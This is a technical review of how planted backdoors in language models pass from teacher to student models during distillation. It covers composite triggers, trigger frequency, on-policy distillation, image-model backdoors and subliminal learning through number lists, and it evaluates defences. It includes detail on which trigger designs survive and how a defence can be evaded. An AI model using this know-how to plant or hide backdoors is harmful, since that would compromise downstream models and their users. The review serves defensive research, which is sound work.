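The Mistral student answers about a fifth of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so its refusals are weak but it shows no sign of the backdoor for unsafe answers. De Muri and colleagues acknowledge that this student and the Qwen student are unsafe even without the trigger. They don't report how students of clean teachers behave in these two families, so the weak refusals may come from the student model itself or from the training data.

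Qwen has by far the highest ASR for unsafe answers, but a smaller conditional gap than Llama 2. Qwen's 18-point gap on 300 requests is too large to be due to chance, so part of the backdoor transferred. But the student's FTR is 45.3%, so most of its unsafe answers to triggered requests would probably have occurred without the trigger.

The results for the Llama 2 student can be compared fairly directly with those for the six older backdoors, because the student is the same kind of model and was trained on the same dataset. The strongest of the older backdoors had an ASR of 93.3% in the teacher and 2.0% in the student. The composite trigger had an ASR of 96.3% in the teacher and 25.3% in the student. Different research groups planted the backdoors in the two teachers in different ways, so the choice of words may not be the only reason the composite trigger survived better.

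The French backdoor clearly transferred in all three pairs, including the one with Mistral, which doesn't share starting weights with Llama 2. On MNIST, by contrast, a trait didn't pass between networks with different starting weights when the student trained on unrelated inputs. With the French backdoor, the student's data contain the trigger words, so the student can learn the teacher's response to them directly.

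French probably transfers better because a model can answer almost any prompt in French, so any ordinary instruction that contains a trigger word can give the student some information about the planted behaviour. For the unsafe behaviour, however, the student has to learn from small changes in the teacher's probability of refusing requests it almost never refuses.

### Putting the trigger words back

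The strongest evidence for component frequency comes from an experiment in which De Muri and colleagues changed only the student's data. They divided Alpaca into instructions with no trigger words and instructions with at least one. They distilled a student on the instructions without trigger words, then repeated the distillation, adding back more of the other instructions each time. The ASR rose steadily for both behaviours.

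In a second version, they first put back the instructions with all three trigger words, then those with two, then those with one. Most of the increase came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, not from the 128 with all three, which suggests that the student didn't need to see the full trigger.

The effect of one-word instructions can come from their number, even if each is less informative than a full trigger. For the linear student described earlier, an instruction with all three words counts as much as nine with a single word, because the teacher's response is three times as large and the student minimises squared error. The 128 full triggers would count as much as about 1,150 one-word instructions, but Alpaca has several thousand of those. De Muri and colleagues also attribute the effect to the number of one-word instructions.

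Putting instructions back also makes the dataset up to about a third larger, so the later students trained for longer. The extra training matters little for French, where halving the number of passes through the data lowered the ASR only from 63.8% to 58.0%. For unsafe answers, the same change lowered the ASR from 23.9% to 12.8%, so longer training may explain part of the increase for unsafe answers.

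The experiment supports component frequency over trigger frequency as an explanation for which backdoors survive, but it doesn't separate component frequency from shared features. A word that appears in a tenth of instructions activates features that the model uses all the time. If the teacher responds to the trigger partly through those features, triggered and ordinary prompts are entangled. Removing the instructions that contain the word makes the word less frequent, but it also makes the shared features active less often.

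### Where frequency falls short

Frequency alone doesn't seem to be enough for a backdoor to survive. A common word occurs in thousands of instructions, and the student sees the complete trigger each time, yet De Muri and colleagues found that one-word triggers produced a low ASR in students, at least for unsafe answers on Alpaca. They don't explain this result, but the teacher may have learned to respond to the word only in harmful requests, which Alpaca hardly contains.

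They also compared six rules for choosing the trigger words, from the most common words in the dataset to words that never occur in it. More frequent words generally transferred better, especially for French, but no rule was best on every dataset. Each set of words required a new teacher, which may have learned its backdoor differently.

The user's training settings can more than double the ASR even when the teacher and the word counts stay the same, although De Muri and colleagues call their method robust to these settings. Training all the student's weights at 2.5 times the standard learning rate raised the ASR for unsafe answers from 23.9% to 59.6%, with an FTR of 5.1%. The student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60% to 51%, a drop the user would probably notice. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised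 the ASR from 22.9% to 48.2% and lowered the MMLU score by only two points.

In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), Sumit, Rahman and colleagues kept the trigger frequency constant. Their trigger is a rare two-letter string that makes the model refuse a request, and they put it in 150 of the student's 3,000 training prompts. In one version the string appeared at a random place in the prompt, and in the other it always came at the end. They also tested six other two-letter strings to see whether the model was responding specifically to the trigger.

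| Student and position of the trigger | Refuses with trigger | Refuses with another string | Refuses with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 16.1% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen, end | 95.0% | 43.7% | 4.5% |
| Llama, random | 47.4% | 28.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama, end | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemma, random | 79.2% | 25.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemma, end | 97.4% | 16.9% | 1.3% |

Every student saw the trigger equally often, and every teacher refused at least 96% of triggered requests, but the students' attack success rates ranged from 16% to 97%. A trigger is easier to learn when its position is fixed, and the model family also matters.

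When the training data contains the full trigger, a student may learn the backdoor without the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts, with human answers to the ordinary ones and the planted refusal for the triggered ones. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests, nearly as many as the distilled students. The Qwen student, the smallest, refused only about 10%, compared with 95% after distillation. A high trigger frequency can therefore produce a backdoor in a student, so finding one doesn't show that the student inherited it from the teacher.

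### The teacher's response to single words

De Muri and colleagues varied how often students saw the trigger words, but not how strongly the teacher responded to a single trigger word. Their explanation depends on that response. If the teacher responded only to the full trigger, like the conjunctive teacher in the linear example, a student would learn nothing about the backdoor from instructions containing only one trigger word, however common they were.

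De Muri and colleagues' training method may have made the teacher more likely to respond to single trigger words. They removed every instruction containing a trigger word from the teacher's clean training data to sharpen the contrast with the poisoned data. The teacher was therefore never trained on a normal answer to an instruction containing just one of the words, so it could learn the backdoor without learning to ignore single trigger words.

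The French teacher's false trigger rate is consistent with such a response. The teacher answered 4.4% of real user prompts in French with no trigger inserted, compared with 0.2% for a clean model, though some of those prompts may have contained trigger words naturally. At the same rate, a user who generated answers to all of Alpaca's instructions would get about 2,300 in French, which the user would easily notice. Students might learn from these visible answers as well as from small shifts in probability, but the visible answers are probably not the main route, because Mansurov and colleagues later found that a composite refusal trigger transferred through a teacher's probabilities but hardly at all through its sampled text.

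The effect of one or two trigger words would be simple to measure directly. As Sumit and colleagues point out, the FTR originally measured how often fragments of a multi-word trigger set off a backdoor. De Muri and colleagues instead measured it on prompts with no trigger inserted, so their FTR doesn't isolate that effect. They also didn't insert other common words as a control, which matters because a model can learn to respond to anything that looks out of place. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, one set of Qwen teachers refused 99.5% of requests with the trigger and 0.3% without it, but also 99.0% of requests that ended in a different two-letter string.

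De Muri and colleagues presented a version of their work at ICLR 2026 that also covers cases where transfer fails and possible defences. A researcher could separate the effect of how often a trigger's component words appear from the effect of how the teacher responds to them by training two teachers on the same trigger until both had the same ASR. One teacher's clean data would include many normal answers to instructions with one or two trigger words, and the other's would include none. If students of the first teacher lost the backdoor and students of the second kept it, even though both groups trained on the same prompts, common trigger words alone would not be enough for transfer.

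## Does it matter what the student sees of the teacher?

The students in De Muri and colleagues' experiments trained on the teacher's probabilities. Many users can't do that because their service returns only text. Others let the student write the responses and use the teacher to score them. The trigger words can be equally common in the prompts in all three cases, so if frequency alone decided what a student inherits, the method of distillation would hardly matter.

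### Sampled text and probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They compared four triggers: an invented word, two five-digit numbers, and a composite of three common words, chosen much as De Muri and colleagues chose theirs. They distilled each teacher into a model of its own size and a smaller one. The students trained on 3,000 examples, none of which showed the backdoor. These were either general questions from a public collection called Dolly or requests to continue a list of numbers. In each case, one student imitated text sampled from the teacher and another matched the teacher's probabilities.

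The backdoor didn't pass through sampled text. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% their base models refused. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.47% on average, and the table shows how much this rate varied.

| Student trained on probabilities | General questions: composite trigger | General questions: three rare triggers | Number lists: composite trigger | Number lists: three rare triggers |
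|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 69.0% | 10.5% to 17.0% | 9.0% | 7.0% to 15.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 19.0% | 6.5% to 11.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% to 8.5% |
| Gemma, larger student | 85.5% | 41.5% to 46.0% | 2.0% | 10.5% to 35.0% |
| Gemma, smaller student | 56.5% | 17.0% to 27.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% to 12.5% |

These students refused at most 6% of the same prompts without the trigger, so the high rates do depend on the trigger.

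The French example from the previous section, in which one trigger word raised the probability of the planted response from 0.01% to 0.7%, suggests why text carries so much less information than probabilities. If 300 of the 3,000 prompts contain such a word, the teacher's sampled text will include only about two planted responses, with about a 12% chance of including none. A student that receives probabilities gets evidence of the increase from all 300 prompts. Common trigger words therefore help only if the student can observe their effect on the teacher's output.

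The composite trigger did best on general questions, where its words are common. On number lists, the larger Gemma student refused 35.0% of prompts with one of the five-digit numbers and only 2.0% with the composite. The lists contain no five-digit numbers but many digits, so the frequency of a trigger's components might explain this result too. That explanation is incomplete, because the same student refused only 16.0% of prompts with the other five-digit number.

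Frequency is a weaker explanation for the rare triggers. One trigger, an invented word, is very unlikely to occur in Dolly, yet the larger Gemma student refused 41.5% of prompts that contained it. This student started from the same base model as its teacher, and a shared base model can help traits pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. The planted behaviour may also matter, since a model can refuse any prompt, whereas De Muri and colleagues tested rare triggers only with harmful requests.

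Some students may also have learned to refuse any prompt that looks wrong. In 14 of 60 refusals, the larger Qwen student described the trigger as an error, for example by calling a five-digit number a mistake in the year. The composite trigger made prompts ungrammatical, and students often responded that they didn't understand the question. The base models answered these prompts, so distillation must have changed the students' behavior. But Mansurov and colleagues didn't insert other stray words as a control or run the backdoor test on students of a clean teacher.

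Most of the results also come from a single training run. The rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test prompts and a sampling error of at most about 3.5 points. The larger Gemma student's rates differ by far more than that, at 85.5% when trained on probabilities and 1.5% when trained on text. Smaller differences between triggers could disappear if someone repeated the training.

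### How exact matching missed every backdoor

Mansurov and colleagues first counted a response as a success only if it contained the exact refusal sentence from the teacher's training. By this test, every student had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, including the one that another language model later scored at 85.5%. The students had learned to refuse but worded their refusals differently. Ignoring case and punctuation didn't help, and searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" both missed refusals and flagged ordinary answers.

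An exact match for the planted sentence could have found little, because a student can refuse most of the time and still almost never use those exact words. In the larger Gemma student trained on general questions, the sentence's average log-probability was −0.58 per token, or about 56% for each token in turn. The sentence has roughly 20 tokens, so the probability of producing all of it is about $e^{-0.58\times20}$, or one in 100,000.

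The second model seems to be a reliable judge. Its labels matched human labels on 49 of 50 sampled responses. For the teachers, which repeat the sentence almost word for word, its refusal rates were within one point of the exact-match rates.

Counting only exact matches is more reliable when the student has trained on the planted sentence. Sumit and colleagues counted a refusal only if the response began with the exact target, and most of their students had seen that target in training. They also trained students on data without triggers and found that these students responded no more to the trigger than to other strings. That null result is weaker evidence, because students that had never seen the sentence might have refused in other words.

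### Benchmark knowledge in lists of numbers

Sampled text does carry some hidden properties. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and distilled them in the same four ways. Students trained only on sampled lists of numbers improved by an average of 3.17 points on GPQA and 2.35 on ARC-Challenge, although the lists contained no questions or answers.

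The GPQA result is weak. The test has 198 questions, so the average gain is about six questions. The smaller Qwen student gained 3.54 points from a teacher trained on the benchmark, but it also gained 2.02 from a clean teacher, a difference of only three questions. The same student's ARC results are more convincing, because it gained 6.31 points from the benchmark-trained teacher and lost 2.56 with the clean one. The Gemma students' ARC scores hardly changed, but the larger one started at 89% and had little room to improve.

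Some of what the students learned from the teachers may be skill at the test format rather than knowledge. The benchmark teachers trained only on the letter of each correct answer, and the test compared the probabilities of those letters.

Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how often each property affects the teacher's output. Benchmark training shifts the teacher's probabilities on many kinds of prompt, so even sampled text contains many small traces of it. A backdoor is supposed to leave the output unchanged until the trigger appears. For the linear student, this means ordinary data often activate the effects of benchmark training but hardly ever activate the backdoor.

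### When the prompts contain the trigger

Training on text sampled from the teacher is much more dangerous if some prompts contain the full trigger, because the teacher then writes out the planted response. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen student trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of requests that ended with the trigger. The rate was about 10% without a teacher and 95% when the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

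The text student and the student without a teacher trained on the same data except for the answers to the 2,850 prompts without the trigger. The increase from about 10% to 62% therefore came from text unrelated to the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student fits the teacher's style more easily, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few triggered examples. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers. Rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style would test this explanation.

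### Students that write their own responses

In on-policy distillation, the student never trains on a response from the teacher, and a clean student will rarely write the planted response itself. Fu and colleagues tested whether this protects the student from the teacher's backdoor, using four pairs of language models in which the students had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Their triggers were uncommon words placed in an irrelevant background sentence, and the main backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The teachers complied with at least 85% of triggered requests and at most 10% of the others.

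When 0.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger, the students' ASR was between 31.7% and 71.7%. The students trained on about 10,000 prompts, so only about 50 contained the trigger, and the students saw each one once. At 2%, the ASR reached 89.2% in one pair. Three other planted behaviours also transferred at 2%: reversing the label of a film review (ASR above 90%), answering like a pirate (69% to 77%), and preferring a particular animal.

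Fu and colleagues tested whether on-policy training makes things worse by distilling the same 3-billion-parameter Llama teacher in four ways, with triggers in 2% of the prompts. They gave every method the same number of examples and roughly the same number of tokens.

| What the student trained on | ASR | FTR | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own responses, with the teacher's probabilities (on-policy) | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 points |
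| The teacher's responses as text | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 points |
| The teacher's responses, with its probabilities (ordinary loss) | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 points |
| The teacher's responses, with its probabilities (on-policy loss) | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 points |

Plain text transfers a 50-point gap here, but it transferred nothing in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments. The obvious difference is that some of the teacher's prompts now contain the trigger, and the teacher responds to it openly.

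The evidence that on-policy distillation is the riskiest method is weaker than the averages suggest. Fu and colleagues don't explain the ± values, but they match standard deviations over three runs with rates that move in steps of 2.5 points, which would fit about 40 test prompts per run. If so, on-policy distillation's 20-point lead over the ordinary loss is about 2.6 standard errors, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level with so few runs. Its lead over the method in the last row is about four standard errors. These two methods use the same loss but differ in who writes the responses, so there is fair evidence that having the student write them helped the backdoor transfer.

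Fu and colleagues filtered harmful responses out of the training, and the ASR still rose with trigger frequency in much the same way. If the filter caught every harmful response, the teacher's probabilities on harmless ones must be enough to pass on the backdoor. The backdoor would then not depend on the student occasionally complying with a harmful request by chance and the teacher rewarding it for continuing.

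### Removing the teacher's reaction to the trigger

Fu and colleagues then changed the teacher's probabilities to see which part of them carries the backdoor. They paired each triggered prompt with a clean version of the same request. For any partial response, the teacher gives one list of log-probabilities for the next token after the clean prompt, $\ell_C$, and another after the triggered prompt, $\ell_T$. These split into a shared part and a part that depends on the trigger:

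$$M=\frac{\ell_C+\ell_T}{2},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\ell_C-\ell_T}{2},\qquad \ell_C=M+\Delta,\quad \ell_T=M-\Delta .$$

In the first test, they removed $\Delta$ and trained the student on the shared part $M$ for both prompts, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. Suppose that the next token decides whether the model complies, and the teacher gives compliance a probability of 5% after the clean prompt and 90% after the triggered one. The rescaled $M$ gives compliance a probability of about 41% after either prompt. Training on it still pushes the student strongly towards compliance, but doesn't link compliance to the trigger.

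In the second test, they kept $\Delta$ at full size but reversed its sign for half of the pairs, so the teacher's signal no longer pointed consistently in one direction. For the reversed pairs, the student learned to comply without the trigger and refuse with it.

Removing $\Delta$ reduced the conditional gap to nearly zero in all four pairs of models. Misdirecting $\Delta$ also weakened the gap, and in some cases made it negative. The first result is almost inevitable, since a teacher that treats both prompts alike can't teach the student to tell them apart. The second is more informative because it rules out the idea that any large disturbance in the teacher's probabilities would produce the backdoor.

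The loss shows how $\Delta$ reaches the student. If $p$ is the student's distribution over tokens $v$, and $q_T$ and $q_C$ are the teacher's distributions with and without the trigger, then the trigger changes the loss by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_T)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_C)=-\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{q_T(v)}{q_C(v)} .$$

The student lowers this quantity by moving probability to tokens that the teacher gives more probability after the trigger. If the loss covers the whole vocabulary, the student doesn't have to generate those tokens first. The factor $p(v)$ weakens the effect for tokens that the student gives very low probability.

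### A defence that rewrites the prompt

Fu and colleagues turned this finding into a defence called Difference Gated Distillation. A language model replaces an uncommon word in the prompt with a synonym, which should remove the trigger if there is one. The student still answers the original prompt, but the teacher computes the response's probabilities twice, once after each version of the prompt. Wherever the two sets differ by more than a threshold, the student trains on the probabilities for the rewritten prompt.

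The defence was the best of the five they tried on the Llama pair with triggers in 2% of the prompts.

| Defence | ASR | FTR | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Difference Gated Distillation | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| ONION (deletes words that look out of place) | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 points |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 points |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 points |
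| Clean fine-tuning | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 points |

ONION has a slightly smaller gap, but its student complies with far more harmful requests, with or without the trigger.

The threshold that produced these results is very low, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0025. This measure averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. In a choice between two words, shifting the probability of one from 46% to 54% exceeds the threshold. Swapping one harmless word for another will often cause a shift of this size, so the defence also changes a lot of ordinary training.

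A tighter limit reduces the student's general abilities. With the limit at 0.0025, the student scored 71.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 59.8% on MMLU. With a looser limit of 0.02, it scored 78.1% and 64.3%, but the ASR rose to 40%. Fu and colleagues don't report these scores for an undefended student, so the full loss could be larger than these differences of 6.8 and 4.5 points. The user also has to run the rewriting and a second pass through the teacher.

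An attacker who knows about the defence can easily evade it, because its first step ignores common words when looking for possible triggers and so would leave De Muri and colleagues' composite triggers in place. Luo and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require guessing the trigger. It limits how much the teacher's feedback on any single token can change the student. This delayed the backdoor in several settings but didn't reliably prevent it.

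### Visual backdoors that appear suddenly

The results for images at first seem to contradict those for text. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that describe images and answer questions about them. A faint textured patch in the corner of an image triggers the backdoor, which makes the model refuse to answer. The table shows results for on-policy students that learned to write captions. The last column is calculated from the number of training steps.

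| Teacher and student | ASR still zero when this share of images had the trigger | First share with an average ASR above 70% | ASR at that share | Triggered images seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 7B | 5% | 10% | 99.1% | 640 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B to 7B | 10% | 12.5% | 99.4% | 800 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 7B | 5% | 10% | 99.7% | 640 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 3B | 7.5% | 10% | 72.8% | 640 |
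| InternVL2.5, 8B to 8B | 0% | 5% | 97.5% | 80 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 2B | 2.5% | 5% | 72.0% | 80 |

The students almost never refused images without the trigger. A small increase in trigger frequency or a little more training could move the ASR from zero to nearly 100%. One LLaVA student went from 0% to about 90% between steps 150 and 200. But students trained on the teacher's fixed responses acquired the backdoor gradually. Near the threshold, results varied greatly between runs. When 7.5% of images had the trigger, the Qwen 7B student's average ASR over three runs was 66.5% with a standard deviation of 57.6, which is consistent with one run at zero and two near 100%.

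Fu and colleagues explain the jump with the on-policy loss. Let $p$ be the student's probability of choosing a refusal word at some point in its response, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, and $h$ the log-odds towards which the teacher pushes it. If the relative probabilities within the refusal words, and within all the others, stay fixed, then a training step changes $z$ in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(h-z).$$

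With the ordinary distillation loss, the step would instead be proportional to $p_T-p$, where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives refusal words a probability of 99% and the student starts at 0.01%. The on-policy step is then about 0.0014, while the ordinary step is 0.99, about 700 times larger. By the time the student reaches 10%, the on-policy step has grown to 0.61. With on-policy distillation, the backdoor therefore stays almost invisible for most of the training and then appears suddenly.

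The student's probabilities are consistent with this. On triggered images, its probability of starting with a refusal word began to rise while the ASR was still zero. An evaluator who measures only ASR at that stage would miss the backdoor already forming.

The choice of tokens in the loss matters for the same reason. When the loss covered only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, reaching a 90% attack success rate (ASR) required triggers in 2.5% of the images, compared with 12.5% when it covered the student's ten most likely tokens. But training on the teacher's tokens also made the student refuse every clean image. It had learned to refuse in general, so its backdoor had no conditional gap between triggered and clean images.

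The sudden rise happens even without fresh responses from the student, though fresh responses made the backdoor appear sooner. Fu and colleagues trained some students on responses that the clean student had written before training began. At step 400, the ASR was 0.4% for these students and 74.0% for students that kept writing new responses. By step 800, it was above 98% for both groups.

As with text, the backdoor survived when the researchers removed the student's planted responses from training, with an ASR between 78% and 99.7%. But the filter may have missed many refusals. In most pairs, at least 1,098 of 1,280 triggered responses remained after filtering, but a student that already refused most triggered images halfway through training should have lost several hundred more. The experiment with responses written in advance is better evidence, because a clean student hardly ever refuses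 to describe a picture.

### Why equal exposure gives unequal results

Trigger frequency clearly matters within each of these experiments, but it doesn't reliably predict ASR across them. About 80 triggered images were enough for the InternVL students, while a LLaVA student still had an ASR of zero after 640. With text, about 50 triggered prompts gave an ASR of at least 31.7%.

Luo and colleagues found similar differences between language models within the Qwen2.5 family. When about 3% of the prompts contained triggers, on-policy students the same size as their teacher reached an ASR of about 67% at 3 billion parameters and 50% at 7 billion. Students smaller than their teacher stayed near zero with the same amount of triggered data.

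Longer training can make up for some of this. Luo and colleagues used only 10 triggered prompts alongside 1,000 clean ones and trained for 16 passes through the data. The 3-billion-parameter student of a same-size teacher was near zero after eight passes but reached about 67% after sixteen. The 7-billion-parameter one reached 27%, and the two smaller students of larger teachers stayed near zero. With about 30 triggered prompts, a 1.5-billion-parameter student went from near zero after eight passes to 81% after sixteen.

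Frequency and training time affect the linear student only through their product, so 10 prompts seen 16 times should have the same effect as 160 prompts seen once. An on-policy student's learning also depends on how likely it was to give the planted response at the start, because its first steps are proportional to that probability. This could partly explain why harmful compliance transferred from about 50 prompts while most of the image models needed hundreds of examples, since chatbots sometimes comply with harmful requests anyway but image models almost never refuse to write a caption. Something else must also matter, because chatbots almost never talk like pirates unprompted, yet that behaviour transferred from about 200 triggered prompts.

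Luo and colleagues suggest that a loss covering only some tokens also delays the backdoor because it gives the student limited feedback. In the 3-billion-parameter pair, the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens grew slowly for eight passes, then rose quickly along with the ASR. A larger overlap might allow the backdoor to transfer, but the overlap would also grow if the student were learning the backdoor for another reason, since a student that imitates its teacher better agrees with it on more tokens.

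## Can a student inherit a trigger it has never seen?

The students in the on-policy experiments saw the full trigger at least a few times. A student can also acquire a backdoor from data that contain no part of the trigger. So far, researchers have shown this only for students that start from the same model as their teacher. The effect is a case of subliminal learning, in which a trait transfers through data unrelated to it.

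### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, and the copy also came to prefer owls. The preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

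They also proved a result about students that share their teacher's starting weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. By the linear approximation used earlier, its output on any input $x$ has then changed by about $g(x)\cdot\Delta_T$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient on that input. If a student at the starting weights takes one small step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher on $x$, its weights move by

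$$\Delta_S=\eta\,\big(g(x)\cdot\Delta_T\big)\,g(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\big(g(x)\cdot\Delta_T\big)^2\ \ge 0 ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step never points away from the teacher's, whatever $x$ is. If the teacher reached its weights by one small step that reduced some loss, the student's step can't increase that loss either, at least to a first approximation.

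This guarantee does not mean that a student will inherit a backdoor. The teacher's loss covers all of its training examples, with and without the trigger, so a student could lower that loss by adopting the general style of the answers without learning to connect the trigger with the planted behaviour. The proof also covers only a single step, so only an experiment can show whether a trigger passes from teacher to student in this way.

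### French answers from lists of numbers

*Beyond Owls* reports such an experiment. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt mentions a female name and in English otherwise. The training data had 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name. Three teachers trained this way answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names seen in training and 95.1% of those with other female names. They never answered in French when a prompt had a male name or no name.

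Each teacher then continued 200,000 short lists of numbers. The researchers removed the answers that the original model would have given anyway. From the rest, they kept the half whose probability under the teacher was highest relative to the original model, which left about 90,000 lists.

For each teacher, a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B learned to match the teacher's probabilities on these lists over 16 passes through the data. The comparison covered only the 29 tokens that occur in valid number lists, so the student's training included no names, no French, and none of the teacher's probabilities for French words.

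The researchers tested each student on 400 questions per condition. The last column is calculated from their figures and explained below.

| Student | French: trained female names | French: unseen female names | French: unseen prompt template | French: male names or no name | Share of teacher's probability gap acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 28% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 25% |
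| 3 | 38.8% | 36.8% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 32% |
| Average | 23.5% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 29% |

Male names are a good control because they differ from the trigger only in gender. The students never answered them in French at any point in training, so they hadn't learned to use French in general or in response to any name. The three students answered 1,200 questions in each control condition, which puts the false trigger rate (FTR) below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. A language classifier labeled fewer than 0.1% of the control answers as French, but the researchers read all of those and found that none was.

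The experiment did not include students trained on a clean teacher's outputs. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that the original model gave no French answers in any condition. Ordinary number lists also seem unlikely to teach a model to answer in French only for women's names.

The students learned similar shares of the backdoor, though their success rates varied widely. To measure this, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of a French and an English answer to the same question, and calculated how much more a female name favours the French answer than a male name does. This difference was 25% to 32% as large in the students as in their teachers. A student may need to learn a certain share of the difference before French becomes its most likely answer, so counting French answers could miss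 a student that had learned only slightly less than that.

### Sampled text needs far more data

A student also inherited the backdoor from sampled number lists, without the teacher's probabilities. This experiment used one student and 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as before. The student gave its first French answer after about 3.4 million examples. At its best checkpoint, it answered in French on 17.0% of prompts with trained female names, but this fell to 8.5% by the end of training. It never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name.

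The factor of 50 is only a rough measure of how much less information text carries, because the experiments also differed in how the teacher got its backdoor and which weights the student trained. The students in the main experiment also saw their lists 16 times, for a total of about 1.4 million examples. Still, Mansurov and colleagues may have found no transfer of refusal backdoors through sampled number lists because their students trained on too little data, only 3,000 examples.

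### An experiment that transferred the behaviour without its trigger

Two researchers got a different result in an earlier informal experiment, which they described in an online forum. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with the name of a certain fruit. The model then answered ordinary prompts without the fruit's name, and the researchers removed answers that mentioned the fruit or anything related to owls. They trained four students on text from backdoored teachers and two control students on text from the original model.

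They asked each model for its favourite animal under ten conditions: one without the trigger, one with it, and eight with another word or string in its place. The students of the backdoored teachers named the owl more often than the controls did, even without the trigger. The trigger seemed to make that answer less common.

Six models and one trigger are a small sample, and the rate varied a lot between the unrelated words, so the drop with the trigger is probably noise. A more serious problem is that the backdoor wasn't well hidden in the teachers. The filter removed 3% to 5% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% of the original model's, and several of the removed answers openly mentioned owls. The students may have inherited this general tendency to mention owls instead of the backdoor. The teachers in *Beyond Owls* didn't have this tendency, perhaps because their training included many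 similar prompts with normal answers.

### Small adapters inherit more than full fine-tuning

*Beyond Owls* trained all its students with LoRA. This method keeps each of the model's weight matrices $W$ fixed and adds to it an adapter $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The adapter's rank, the number of columns in $B$, limits how many independent directions training can change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 trainable numbers, while full fine-tuning would change all 16.8 million.

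The backdoor transferred well only with certain adapters. The 23.5% average comes from rank-8 adapters on the attention layers alone. With rank-8 adapters on all layers of both teacher and student, the students gave French answers to at most 1.0% of prompts with female names. Rank-1 adapters on all layers gave 3.5%.

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of rank more systematically, varying the student's rank from 1 to 256 and tuning the learning rate for each rank, with the adapters kept on the attention layers. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and progressively worse from rank 32 upwards. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer it at any learning rate they tried, whether it changed all the weights or only those in the attention layers. Yet the fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's probabilities on number lists as closely as the students with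 adapters did.

This result comes from one teacher, with only one run each for rank 256 and full fine-tuning. Transfer was still rising when training stopped, so the pattern might change with longer training.

Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 distinct lists, the preference transferred strongly under full fine-tuning too. The backdoor experiment used only about 91,000 lists, so more data might have transferred the backdoor.

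Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student must find a simple change that fits all the lists, and that the teacher's preference is such a change. A student with more freedom can fit individual lists in ways unrelated to that preference. To test this, they restricted a large adapter in another way, by penalising large weights. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student named the cat 78% of the time with the penalty and never without it. Repeating a small set of lists many times helped less than adding new ones, which also fits the explanation, because a student can memorise repeated lists.

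A backdoor may need a slightly higher rank than a preference because it is more complex. When Feng and colleagues reduced the backdoored teacher's adapter to its strongest direction in each matrix, the teacher still gave nearly all its French answers, but it needed about three directions to keep its full probability gap. For preferences, one or two directions produced most of the effect. The best rank for the student may instead depend on the rank of the teacher's adapter, which was 8.

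### Copies that fit equally well but inherit different traits

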